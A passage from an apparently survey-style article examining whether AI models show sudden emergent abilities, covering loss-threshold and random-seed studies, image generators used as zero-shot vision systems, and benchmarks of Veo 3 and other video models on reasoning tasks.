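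Du and colleagues think the same mistake affected the LaMDA result, and that on each of the four tasks Schaeffer's team showed, only the largest LaMDA did better than chance. That conclusion depends on Du and colleagues' guess about how Schaeffer's team had adjusted the scores for the number of options. Even if they guessed wrong, scores on any measure, continuous or not, have to be compared with a baseline suited to the task, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also argues.

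Du's threshold is more a bend in the curve than a leap, because scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. The team scored the maths problems only by exact match, not with smoother measures. The 2.2 figure also applies only to their training text and tokenizer.

A threshold in loss can easily look like a threshold in size. With the amount of training text fixed, Du's team uses the scaling law

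loss = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are positive constants. If an ability requires the loss to fall below η, the model needs at least N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. OpenAI trained all eight GPT-3 models on the same number of tokens, so an ability with a loss threshold would have seemed to require a certain size. Training a smaller model on more text could have produced it too. Du's team points to LLaMA-13B, a later model from Meta that beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters.

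### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Charts like these usually show one training run at each size. The random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, can also affect what the network learns. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured that effect in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training many copies of a network that differed only in the seed.

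Researchers trained 200 small networks at each size, each with a different random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into one group that could do the longer sums and another that mostly could not. The share of successful networks generally grew gradually with size, but the most common score jumped when the successful group became the larger one. A researcher could show either a smooth trend or a sudden jump by choosing which seed to plot.

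For example, suppose a small model has a 20% chance of learning a task, a medium one 50% and a large one 80%. If a laboratory trains one of each, there is a 32% chance that only the large one succeeds (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8). The laboratory might then conclude that only the large model can learn the task, even though one in five small models would have learned it.

Zhao's team also rescored each sum by the loss on its worst token, which has no built-in threshold, and the copies still fell into two groups. The difference between success and failure was therefore real and not a product of the scoring, which counts against the mirage argument. The result also counts against the idea that an ability appears at a definite size. The networks did need a minimum capacity (three layers, or two attention heads in each layer), but individual runs often failed well above that minimum.

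Results split even more cleanly on a grammar task, in which the team trained networks to turn sentences such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. Most of the six-layer networks applied the correct rule to every test sentence, and some got every sentence wrong. The three-layer networks scored about 70% and followed neither rule consistently.

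The experiment closest to a working language model used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Zhao's team reset part of each model to random values 80 times and trained the resulting copies further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups by score, while the copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. The lower group scored near 0% because those copies had not learned to reply with one of the options. The split therefore mostly reflected whether a copy had learned the answer format, which is a modest ability compared with knowing law or medicine.

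Nobody knows how much of GPT-3's jump in arithmetic was luck, because no laboratory is likely to train a model that size dozens of times. Zhao and colleagues used small networks and partly reset ones for the same reason.

### Sudden changes during training

Other recent research follows a single model through training. In grokking, a network gets its training examples right early but fails on new ones until much later, when it suddenly starts to succeed on those too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that test accuracy can stay flat while a hidden mechanism forms, then rise once the mechanism becomes usable. Branwen similarly conjectures that in GPT-3's addition, a general procedure eventually replaces a memorised list.

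A language model's loss can also stay level for a time and then drop abruptly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such drops to attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. Models learn these patterns abruptly, and larger models learn them sooner on average. The paper supports an older hypothesis that loss falls smoothly overall because a model learns many separate skills, each suddenly but at different times. If so, a smooth scaling law is compatible with sudden abilities. Abrupt learning would also help explain Zhao's results, because a run that ended just before the model learned a pattern would look like a failure.

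Evidence from inside the network needs more caution. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) examined 19 saved stages in the training of Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Two measures of its internal activity jumped together very early in training, between steps 256 and 512, while a third changed without a jump. These measures are not test scores, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a network's internals and behaviour may change at different times, and that one may change abruptly while the other changes gradually.

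Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a network of only 3.6 million parameters letter by letter on a small collection of Shakespeare. They report that its output changed suddenly from fragments to whole words, at a point where its loss curve showed nothing unusual. A result from one tiny model is weak evidence about large ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends a stronger test, altering the suspected mechanism to see whether the ability changes with it.

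### Which jumps survive, and who should care

The mirage argument works best against claims that small models cannot do a task at all, when the task has a long answer and every part must be right. Four-digit addition is the clearest case. The argument is weaker for multiple-choice exams because, even on a smooth measure, Du's models did no better than guessing until their loss passed the threshold. But Du's and Zhao's results count just as strongly against the claim that an ability needs a particular number of parameters, since longer training or a luckier run can produce it in a smaller model. The best-supported claim is the narrower one that a model can acquire an ability abruptly during a single training run. It is still unclear how much this contributes to the jumps between finished models of different sizes.

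*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but improves steadily under a finer one. It probably shouldn't for someone studying how networks learn, because the jump reflects the score more than the learning. But the pass-or-fail score may be the one that matters to someone who wants to use the model. A five-digit account number with one wrong digit is useless, and Wei and colleagues considered exact match the only sensible score for unscrambling a word. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure arguably depends on what people want.

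The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole job 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the job 82% of the time. A gain of only four points per step therefore turns a tool that usually fails into one that usually works. Because a field's models can suddenly become more useful in this way without any sudden change in what they have learned, a claim of a GPT-3-style jump needs evidence that what they learned also changed suddenly.

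## Images: from Image GPT to general image editors

In 2020, the year it released GPT-3, OpenAI also applied its language-model method to images. *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, by Chen, Radford and colleagues, introduced Image GPT, which kept the design of GPT-2 almost unchanged but learned to predict the next pixel instead of the next piece of text.

### Predicting pixels

To turn each picture into a sequence, the team shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels (up to 64 by 64 for the largest model), reduced its colours to a palette of 512, and read it row by row from the top. At the smallest size, this gives 1,024 tokens. The design did not encode which pixels are neighbours, so the network had to learn from the data that, at this size, the pixel directly above is 32 places back in the sequence.

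Image GPT could complete half a picture convincingly, but a user could not ask it for anything else. *Image GPT*, OpenAI's web article about the same work, suggests this may be because text often contains tasks along with their answers, as Radford's team had argued for GPT-2, whereas a sequence of pixels doesn't contain the name of what it shows.

Chen's team therefore used a linear probe to measure indirectly what the model had learned. They froze the weights, ran labelled photographs through the network, recorded the activity in one of its layers, and fitted a simple classifier to those numbers. If the classifier can tell a dog from a truck, the network must already represent them differently. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the probe was right 96.3% of the time with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, compared with 94% for a well-known network trained on labelled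 photographs. The middle layers worked best, perhaps because the later ones return to predicting the next pixel.

On ImageNet, a much harder collection with a thousand classes, accuracy depended heavily on model size. The probe scored 41.9% with 76 million parameters, 54.5% with 455 million and 60.3% with 1.4 billion. Accuracy rose by about 16 points per tenfold increase in parameters in the first step and 12 in the second, so there is no jump. A model with 6.8 billion parameters, larger pictures and extra training data reached 72.0%. SimCLR, a method designed for images, reached 76.5% with 375 million parameters. According to OpenAI, the 1.4-billion-parameter Image GPT took about 2,500 days of computing on one graphics chip, while a rival with similar accuracy took about 70.

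Accuracy rose as the loss fell, but at the same loss the larger models did better. By contrast, the language models of Du's team scored about the same at equal loss, whatever their size. Loss alone was therefore a poorer guide to what these image models had learned.

All of these accuracy figures come from classifiers fitted to labelled examples. Image GPT is good evidence that a network learns about objects by predicting pixels, but it provides little evidence about whether an image model can take on a new task from a prompt.

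### One formula for several kinds of data

Later in 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* that the loss followed one formula for images, video, pairs of pictures and captions, and mathematics problems, with different constants for each kind of data. The formula fitted whether the OpenAI team varied the number of parameters or the amount of computation, and Du's team later used it for language. Its floor, L∞, can be read as a measure of randomness in the data, which no model could predict. But if a different design could get below it, the floor would partly reflect the limits of the model.

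The formula made a GPT-3 for images look plausible, since larger models would keep getting better at prediction, but it didn't cover what they would be able to do. Henighan's team also fine-tuned some of their image models to classify pictures. Classification kept improving smoothly even as the generative loss levelled off, so models can make useful progress even when their loss barely falls.

### Captions as instructions

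DALL-E, which OpenAI presented in January 2021, let users describe the picture they wanted. OpenAI trained the 12-billion-parameter model on captioned pictures to take a caption as text tokens and then predict the picture as image tokens. Drawing from a description was therefore a task the model was trained to do, with captions serving as requests and pictures as answers. A convincing picture of something nobody has photographed may be a new combination, but producing it is still the same kind of task.

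DALL-E showed signs of untaught abilities. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) gave the model a photograph of a cat as the top half of a picture and asked for "the exact same cat on the top as a sketch on the bottom". It could sometimes do this, although it hadn't been trained to convert one picture into another. OpenAI's announcement also described a test on Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve filling in the missing corner of a pattern. DALL-E often continued simple patterns but solved almost none of the hardest set, and it generally did worse when the researchers inverted the colours, which wouldn't make the puzzles harder for a person. These results were closer to GPT-2's weak summaries than to GPT-3's reliable two-digit sums.

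Google's Parti is more useful for separating out the effect of size, because Yu, Xu and colleagues trained it at four sizes: 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters (*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, 2022). Like DALL-E, Parti used a separate network to convert pictures into tokens. Each token stood for a small patch of the picture and came from a vocabulary of 8,192. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels became 1,024 tokens, compared with 196,608 raw colour values.

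Yu and colleagues found that picture quality and match to the text improved consistently with model size. The largest Parti model was best at complicated scenes and at prompts that required knowledge of the world. It also achieved a record score of 7.23 on FID, a measure of how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones (lower is better). Yu and colleagues call this score zero-shot because the model had not trained on the test's own photographs, although it had been trained to generate pictures from text.

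### Spelling

Legible text in images is the best-known ability that seemed to arrive with Parti's largest version. In Google's published comparison, the four models drew a kangaroo holding a sign with the words "Welcome Friends!", and only the 20-billion-parameter model spelled them correctly. Spelling is hard for Parti, as word puzzles were for GPT-3, because the model receives the prompt as tokens rather than letters.

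However, one kangaroo example is weak evidence for a jump. A sign looks wrong if a single letter is wrong, so the all-or-nothing effect from GPT-3's arithmetic applies here too. Counting wrong letters over many signs might show steady improvement. There was also no model between 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. By default, the software drew 16 pictures for each prompt and ranked them by how well they matched the text, which favours a model that spells correctly only some of the time.

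There is firmer evidence of a sudden jump in models' ability to read text in images. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) followed the training of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. They showed it pictures of written sentences and checked whether it ranked the right sentence first among 3,000. It mostly failed until it had seen about 200 million training examples, then improved abruptly, eventually passing 70% accuracy. Its ability to recognise ordinary objects, by contrast, improved steadily from early in training. The abrupt improvement in reading came at about the same point in three training runs of different planned lengths.

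Ranking first is a pass-or-fail measure, so part of this jump may come from the scoring. Given a written sentence, the same models found the photograph it described less than about 10% of the time, which suggests that they matched the words more than they understood them. CLIP only recognises pictures, so the result doesn't show that image generators learn to write just as abruptly. Generators could already write by then, since Park and colleagues used a public one, FLUX.1 dev, to make the pictures of sentences, and discarded the illegible ones.

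### Asking an image editor to see

Current systems can edit a picture according to an instruction, so researchers can present many vision tasks as edits. For segmentation (marking exactly which pixels belong to an object), the instruction might be to make the dog white and everything else black. For depth estimation, it might be to make near things bright and distant things dark.

In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) tested this on 11 public benchmarks, using 500 pictures from each. They did no fine-tuning and used the same fixed software to score every generator's pictures. The generators included Google's Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, ByteDance's Seedream, Black Forest Labs' Flux.2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Edit.

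In the table, overlap is the area shared by the drawn and true regions divided by the area covered by at least one of them, averaged over the pictures. Higher overlap and lower errors are better.

| Task | Best generator without fine-tuning | Best specialised system tested |
|---|---|---|
| Marking an object from an indirect description (ReasonSeg), overlap | Nano Banana 2: 70.3% | SAM 3 with a language model: 62.5% |
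| Marking a described object in a photograph (RefCOCO), overlap | Nano Banana Pro: 70.7% | Qwen3-VL-SAMTok, trained on this benchmark: 79.4% |
| Marking objects in paintings, overlap | Nano Banana 2: 82.5% | Qwen3-VL-SAMTok: 75.5% |
| Marking objects in Japanese comics, overlap | Nano Banana Pro: 55.9% | SAM 3 with a language model: 18.0% |
| Depth in indoor photographs, average error | GPT-Image-2: 11.2% | Depth Anything V2: 4.5% |
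| Counting objects, average error | Nano Banana 2: 7.3 objects | CountGD++: 16.7 objects |

The specialists still do better on ordinary photographs, which they were designed for, but the generators do better when the pictures are unusual or the request requires some reasoning, such as working out that "the source of the dairy we eat" refers to a cow. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model that can read pictures, counted objects more accurately than the generators and the specialists. It answered with a written number and was off by 4.4 on average.

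The depth row leaves out Qwen-Edit, whose error was only 5.6%, because Alibaba's report says the model's training data included depth examples. The scores measure only relative depth. Di and colleagues stretched and shifted each generated depth map to fit the true distances before measuring the error, so a model could do well without showing whether a wall was two metres away or four.

Results also varied widely between products. On ReasonSeg, GPT-Image-2 scored 41.6%, while Seedream 5.0, Flux.2 and Qwen-Edit scored between 21% and 26%. The older Seedream 4.5 produced no usable segmentation. Four other open models, three of them designed to both understand and generate images, usually returned the original image with changed colours.

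Some of these failures have little to do with finding the objects. GPT-Image-1 and 1.5 tended to redraw the scene, so their answers didn't line up with the original pixels. GPT-Image-2 more than doubled its overlap on one set of photographs, from 24.6% to 52.5%, when the prompt specified a white object on a black background. It could evidently already find many of the objects, but didn't present them in the expected format without that instruction. The Nano Banana models scored about the same with short and long prompts.

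No generator could reliably estimate surface normals, which are the directions that visible surfaces face. The output image encodes three directions as red, green and blue. Some of the images looked right at a glance but were badly wrong when the team checked them.

### What a little fine-tuning adds

Earlier in 2026, Google researchers had shown that a generator can do this task after further training. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) trained Nano Banana Pro on its usual data mixed with a small share of vision tasks. The resulting model, Vision Banana, uses one set of weights for every task and always outputs an image.

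The extra training taught it exact colour codes. For depth, the code first converts a distance d in metres into a number between 0 and 1:

f(d) = 1 − 1 / (1 + d/10)²

A distance of one metre becomes 0.17, ten metres becomes 0.75 and a hundred metres becomes 0.99. Three quarters of the range therefore covers the nearest ten metres, where a robot, for example, most needs precision. Each number then maps to a colour on a fixed path from black through the bright colours to white. Software can reverse both steps to recover distances in metres from the finished picture.

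Gabeur and colleagues call their results "zero-shot transfer", meaning that Vision Banana had not trained on data from the benchmark being tested. It had trained on the same kinds of task, so in the GPT-3 sense these are fine-tuned results. The table gives segmentation scores on each benchmark's usual measure, where higher is better.

| Benchmark | Vision Banana | Best rival not trained on the benchmark | Best listed system trained on it |
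|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 | 84.2 |
| Described objects (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Indirect descriptions (ReasonSeg) | 79.3, with Gemini | 77.0, with Gemini | 65.0 |
| Separating objects of one kind (SA-Co/Gold) | 47.5, with Gemini | 24.6 | 61.2 |

Vision Banana beats the other systems that weren't trained on each benchmark's data, although on RefCOCOg the margin is tiny. Systems that were trained on that data still do much better on three of the four benchmarks. Gemini, Google's language model, also did part of the work on two of the four. On ReasonSeg it turned the puzzling request into a plain description, and on SA-Co/Gold it determined whether the object was in the picture.

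Vision Banana's results on 3D tasks are close to those of specialist models. On four depth benchmarks, an average of 92.9% of its estimates counted as accurate, compared with 91.8% for the specialist Depth Anything 3. On a fifth, nuScenes, which consists of driving scenes, it scored 64.3%, compared with 84.0% for another specialist. Vision Banana's surface normal estimates for indoor scenes were off by 15.5 degrees on average, about one degree better than the best specialist's. The fine-tuning seems to have done little harm to its ability to generate and edit images. Human judges preferred its generated images to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5% of the time, and its edits 47.8% of the time.

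Gabeur's team concludes that Nano Banana Pro already understood the scenes and that fine-tuning only unlocked that understanding. Scores from the untuned model support this conclusion for segmentation. Di and colleagues got 70.2% on ReasonSeg from Nano Banana Pro without help from the team or a separate language model. The two studies used different prompts and samples, so the difference between their scores does not measure what fine-tuning added.

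Surface normals are a harder case for the claim. The untuned model failed, so either it had already learned the shapes but not the colour code, or it learned about shapes during the fine-tuning. The small share of vision data favours the first explanation, but a small share of a very large training run can still be many examples. Giving a much weaker generator the same fine-tuning would help decide between them. If it did nearly as well, the new data would explain most of the result.

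There is some evidence of transfer between tasks. Vision Banana learned to follow free-form descriptions in one type of segmentation and could then follow them in others. When prompted to give each crescent-shaped croissant its own colour, it left out the croissants of other shapes. This is a modest extension of its training, which had not combined free-form descriptions with this type of segmentation.

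### Size, or everything else?

Parti and Qwen-Edit both have about 20 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the difference in what they can do. Parti could only generate images from text, while Qwen-Edit, more than three years newer, can follow an instruction about an existing picture and estimate depth. Flux.2, with 32 billion parameters, failed completely at depth, although Di's team ran a compressed version of it. Alibaba's training data is the likelier reason for Qwen-Edit's success.

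Captions probably account for much of the change from Image GPT to DALL-E, since they connected pictures with requests. They can't explain the improvement within the Parti family, because all four sizes learned from the same mixture of data, which included captions written by another model. Parti is therefore the best evidence that scale alone makes pictures better. The comparison is imperfect because the 20-billion-parameter model by default started with a text encoder already trained on ordinary web text, but this had made only a marginal difference at 3 billion parameters.

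Diffusion seems to have mattered less than its popularity suggests. In 2022, diffusion systems such as DALL-E 2 and Imagen produced much better pictures than earlier models that predicted image tokens. Parti then matched or beat them on the standard measure while still predicting tokens. It did borrow one technique from diffusion research, called guidance, which makes two predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

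guided prediction = prediction without the text + λ × (prediction with the text − prediction without it)

If λ is 1, this equals the prediction with the text. A larger λ pushes the picture further towards the description. Yu and colleagues found that guidance made pictures match difficult prompts significantly better without adding parameters.

The contribution of language models is the hardest to isolate in current products. Google also calls Nano Banana Pro "Gemini 3 Pro Image", and its advantage on ReasonSeg may owe much to the language side of the system, which could infer that dairy comes from a cow before drawing anything. But a strong language model isn't enough. When Di's team replaced the 8-billion-parameter language model in the SAM 3 pipeline with a 32-billion-parameter one, the pipeline's ReasonSeg score rose by less than two points and stayed well below Nano Banana's.

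### Images against the four tests

The best image editors come fairly close to GPT-3 in breadth. With the same weights, they can draw, edit, segment, count and judge relative depth. However, these vision tasks all involve recolouring or marking a picture, so they vary less than translation, trivia and arithmetic. The editors also clearly fail at estimating surface normals.

Google and OpenAI do not disclose their training data, so it is uncertain whether their models were trained on these tasks. The comics and paintings are the most persuasive evidence that they were not, because a generator may well have seen plenty of both but is unlikely to have seen many with the outlines of objects marked. Still, Qwen-Edit's depth examples show that developers sometimes train a model on a task that outsiders later test.

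The evidence for a sudden gain is weak. Image GPT's accuracy rose fairly evenly with size, and the 2026 studies compare products at one point in time instead of following a trend. A modest improvement in alignment could explain the apparent jump from GPT-Image-1.5, which did not produce usable segmentations, to GPT-Image-2, which does. The older model's main fault was that its segmentations didn't line up with the original image.

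For current image editors, the evidence is weakest on the effect of scale. Image GPT and Parti came in several sizes, but Chen's team tested Image GPT's features with a classifier, and Yu's team tested the pictures Parti generated from text. Nobody has yet published the equivalent of GPT-3's eight models for a modern editor, with several sizes trained on the same data and tested on tasks such as segmentation and depth estimation. Nano Banana's abilities therefore can't yet be attributed to its size.

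## Video: Veo 3 and tasks it was not trained for

A video model can show movement, such as a dot travelling through a maze, while an image editor can only draw the route. In September 2025, Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this ability could make a video model a general tool for vision, as GPT-3 had become for language. They generated 18,384 videos with Google's Veo 3 and its predecessor, Veo 2, without fine-tuning either model.

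### A first frame and an instruction

For each task, the researchers gave Veo a picture to use as the first frame and described in words what should happen next. Veo then generated an eight-second video of 192 frames. For edge detection (finding the outlines in a photograph), the researchers prompted it to turn all the edges into black lines and then fade out everything else. For a maze, a red circle had to slide along the white path to a green circle without crossing the black walls.

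The prompts also had to counter Veo's tendency to move the camera, animate things that should stay still and keep changing the picture after it has solved the task. Many of them end with "no zoom, no pan". In one task the team also asked for a spinning colour wheel in the corner, which gave Veo something harmless to move.

### Sixty-two tasks

For a broad survey, the team tried 62 tasks twelve times each and sorted them into four groups.

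| Kind of task | Often solved (out of 12) | Rarely solved (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Sharpening a blurred photograph: 12 | Colouring each object separately: 4 |
| Modelling the world | Reflections in a rolling metal ball: 12 | Lighting a Bunsen burner under a material: 3 |
| Manipulating | Opening a jar with robot hands: 12 | Adding colour to a grey photograph: 1 |
| Reasoning | Continuing a row of arrows: 12 | Popping numbered bubbles in order: 1 |

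The success rates depend on what counts as a solution. When Veo 3 had to get a walnut out of an aquarium, it used a tool in 11 of 12 videos, but something passed through the glass in all but one of them.

The 62 tasks also can't be used to estimate how much of vision Veo 3 can do. Continuing rows of dots, arrows, circles and squares counts as four tasks. Every task with a right answer worked at least once, because the team put the ones that failed in a separate list of nearly twenty. In those, Veo 3 could not tie a knot, fold a T-shirt, find the word "cheat" in a grid of letters or move a sofa between rooms without bending it. It also pushed a golf ball through the neck of a vase that was too narrow for the ball. Publishing these failures makes the study more credible.

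### Seven tasks with scores

Wiedemer and colleagues tested both Veo 3 and Veo 2 on seven tasks, using larger sets of pictures. For most tasks, they report pass@10, which gives credit if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Where the score is a number between 0 and 1, they take the best of the ten.

| Task | Veo 3, best of ten attempts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detection | 0.77 | Specialised model: 0.90 |
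| Separating one to three large objects | 0.74 | Google's image editor Nano Banana: 0.73 |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture | 93% | Guessing: 69% |
| Mazes of 5 by 5 cells | 78% | Veo 2: 14% |

The edge score counts both missed and false edges, and a perfect score is 1. Veo 3 lost some points for outlining leaves and tyre treads that the human annotators had left out, so part of its gap to the specialised model may be due to incomplete annotations.

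In the animal task, Veo had to line up between one and nine animals on a white background so that software could count them. A system that guessed the number would be right one time in nine, and at least once in ten guesses 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 69% of the time. Veo 2 did about that well. Veo 3 scored 93%, which is clearly better than guessing but less impressive when compared with 69% than on its own.

The same arithmetic applies to the mazes. If they were all equally hard, Veo 3's 78% success rate within ten attempts would imply a rate of 14% per attempt, since 1 − 0.86¹⁰ is about 0.78. Veo 2's rate per attempt would be about 1.5%, so the improvement was large even though neither model was dependable. Some mazes are surely easier than others, so Veo 3's rate per attempt is probably higher than 14%.

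Veo 3 also beat Veo 2 and Nano Banana by a wide margin at completing the mirror image of a coloured pattern. When asked to edit photographs, it preserved detail well but often added unwanted movement.

Veo 3 had more trouble with analogies. These show one object before and after a change, and the model has to apply the same change to another object. Software compared the result with three possible answers, so guessing would score 33%. Veo 3 could handle changes of colour and size but scored below 33% on reflections and rotations. It usually reflected or rotated the object, but along the wrong axis. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts lowered the score further, so the mistake was systematic. Veo 2 tended to copy the object unchanged.

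### Chain-of-frames

Language models often solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that the frames of a video can serve the same purpose, which they call chain-of-frames. In a maze, each frame shows the circle a little further along, so the model could in principle work out the route in small steps.

The comparison is inexact for diffusion models. They typically refine all the frames of a clip together, so the order in which the frames play is not the order in which the model computed the answer.

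The maze results give the idea some support. Nano Banana, which has to draw the whole route in one picture, failed completely on irregular mazes. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did poorly when given the maze as a picture. When given the maze as text, it beat Veo 3 on small mazes but did worse than Veo 3 on 9-by-9 mazes. But Nano Banana did as well as Veo 3 or better on rectangular mazes, so solving those doesn't seem to require a sequence of frames.

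The mirror-image results are also hard to explain with the chain-of-frames idea. Veo 3 did best, out of ten prompts, with one that included the instruction to reflect the pattern "instantly", getting 48% of the familiar shapes and 68% of the random patterns right on a single attempt. With a prompt to fill in the cells one by one, it got 32% and 12%. The team recommends asking for gradual changes in tasks such as mazes and instant ones when the goal is a finished picture. That may well be right, but it implies that chain-of-frames helps with only some visual problems.

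A more direct check is to give a model more frames. *V-ReasonBench* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared shorter and longer videos from OpenAI's Sora 2 on tasks such as Sudoku. Doubling the length did not reliably improve the answers, and some of the longer videos ended with unrelated objects in the picture. If extra frames worked like extra written reasoning, they would probably help more often.

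### How much credit belongs to Veo 3?

A language model rewrites Veo's prompts, so some of the reasoning may come from it rather than from the video model. Wiedemer and colleagues treat the two as one system. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro alone on mazes, mirror images and a robot navigation task, and the results make it unlikely that the rewriter simply supplied the answers. The rewriter could still have helped by describing the tasks more clearly, and the test did not cover most of the 62 tasks.

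Later work suggests that such help matters. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) describes a prompt rewriter trained by trial and error for Wan 2.2, an open video model from Alibaba. Rewarding the rewriter for finding the correct solution as well as for using the right format raised Wan's score on Luo's benchmark from 40.3 to 43.4, and two further rewards raised it to 44.5. The gain is modest, but it came from the instructions and would be easy to mistake for better reasoning by the video model.

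The researchers themselves judged which videos in the 62-task survey succeeded. That matters little for a maze, but more for a montage of how to roll a burrito. They present these success rates as rough estimates and rely on the seven scored tasks for firmer evidence. Most of that scoring was automatic, but three people rated the edits and Gemini rated the analogies. Gemini's ratings matched the researchers' on more than 88% of a sample.

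Some of the scores also come from the best frame. Veo 3's 0.74 for separating objects is the highest score among all 1,920 frames of ten videos. Many of those frames are nearly identical, but someone who did not have the answer would not know which to pick. The team calls the best-frame score an upper limit and also reports scores for the last frame, which can be too low because Veo keeps animating the picture after solving the task.

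Prompt wording also made a large difference. Across the ten prompts for the mirror-image task, success on random patterns ranged from 4% to 68%. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that their scores are a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, since a better prompt may exist. This is fair when judging whether the model has an ability at all. But a user who types the first reasonable request is likely to do worse than the published scores, because the team chose its prompts carefully.

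### Tests by other researchers

Two other groups published benchmarks within months. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen et al., 2025) introduced MME-CoF, which has 59 prompts in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, charts and medical scans. Each model made six videos per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated every video from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The other benchmark, V-ReasonBench, has 326 puzzles in four classes. Each model had five attempts at each puzzle and passed if the last frame of any attempt was right.

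| Model | MME-CoF, out of 4 | V-ReasonBench, % |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 1.72 | 43.9 |
| Hailuo-02 | not tested | 37.5 |
| Veo (3 and 3.1) | 1.45 | 24.3 |
| Vidu Q2 | not tested | 16.7 |
| Kling (v1 and 2.5 Turbo Pro) | 0.64 | 11.3 |
| Seedance 1.0 (Pro and Lite) | 1.41 | 10.7 |

Where the table gives two versions of a model, the earlier one in the brackets took MME-CoF.

Even the low MME-CoF scores overstate the models' ability, because the total averages five ratings, some of which are for video quality. Kling scored 2.43 for a steady picture and 0.01 for following the instructions. Sora 2 had the highest score for following instructions, at 0.59. With about five prompts per category, the benchmark is too small to rank models in any one skill, but no model came close to doing well overall.

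Guo and colleagues also examined Veo 3's videos closely and found that it could locate a clearly visible handbag and follow a short path with few turns, but often failed when the object was small or the path long. When it had to manipulate a cucumber, it generated a new one, and when it only had to zoom in on medical scans, it distorted them. Motion often looked right for a moment but broke basic physical laws, though only controlled experiments can establish whether a video model has learned such laws. The team concluded that video models were "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own and might work better alongside a language model.

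V-ReasonBench depends less on a language model's judgement. For many of the puzzles, software compares regions or grid cells with the correct final picture, because Luo and colleagues found that vision-language models misjudge small cells and thin lines. The pass-or-fail results matched those of human examiners 97% of the time.

Sora 2's lead comes largely from one class of puzzles, which includes arithmetic, Sudoku, noughts and crosses, and predicting the output of computer code. It solved 72% of these, and Veo 3.1 solved 26%. A language model could solve such puzzles before the video model starts, as Wiedemer's team suspected for Sudoku, so a high score is weak evidence of visual reasoning. Every model did poorly on the 30 physics puzzles, which cover sliding blocks, connected vessels and melting ice, even with five attempts at each. Sora 2 solved 8, Veo 3.1 solved 10, and Hailuo-02 and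 Vidu Q2 solved 11 each.

Checking only the last frame can also hide mistakes. In one of Luo's examples, a mouse reaches the cheese at the end of a maze after walking through solid walls. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) measured how common this is. Veo 3.1 scored 66% and Sora 2 scored 70% when judged by the last frame, but both scored below 30% when judged by the whole video. More than half of the apparently correct answers therefore came from videos with an invalid step.

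This is a serious problem for chain-of-frames, since if a video contains a wrong step but still reaches the right answer, the model probably didn't use that step to work out the answer. It does not undermine Veo 3's original maze score, because Wiedemer's software tracked the circle frame by frame and rejected any video in which the circle crossed a wall.

### Fine-tuned video models

Veo 3 could separate the foreground from the background but could not shade a picture by distance, and it coloured surfaces inconsistently by direction. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fine-tuned video model can estimate both depth and surface direction. The paper's system, GenCeption, is based on Wan 2.1. It takes a video and a short text naming the task, and returns a version of the video in which the colours encode the answer.

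GenCeption learned all its tasks from labelled examples. Most came from 7,500 computer-generated videos of people, for which the software that drew the scene also supplied the exact distances and surface directions. To learn to mark objects from a description, the model trained on real labelled videos, including the MeViS collection, which also supplied one of the benchmarks. Fine-tuning also changed how the model works. Wan normally needs 50 steps to turn noise into a video, while GenCeption converts the input in a single pass. Its results are therefore evidence about what Wan learned in pretraining, but not about chain-of-frames or what a prompt alone can achieve.

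Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Wan, in one of the few studies to test how a video model's size affects its scene understanding. The table shows the average error in estimated depth over three benchmarks, as a share of the true distance.

| Model | Videos with depth labels | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | 7,500 | 12.2% |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion parameters | 7,500 | 9.3% |
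| Wan 2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | 8,080 | 9.4% |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion parameters | 8,080 | 7.1% |
| D4RT, a specialised model | About 1 million | 8.2% |
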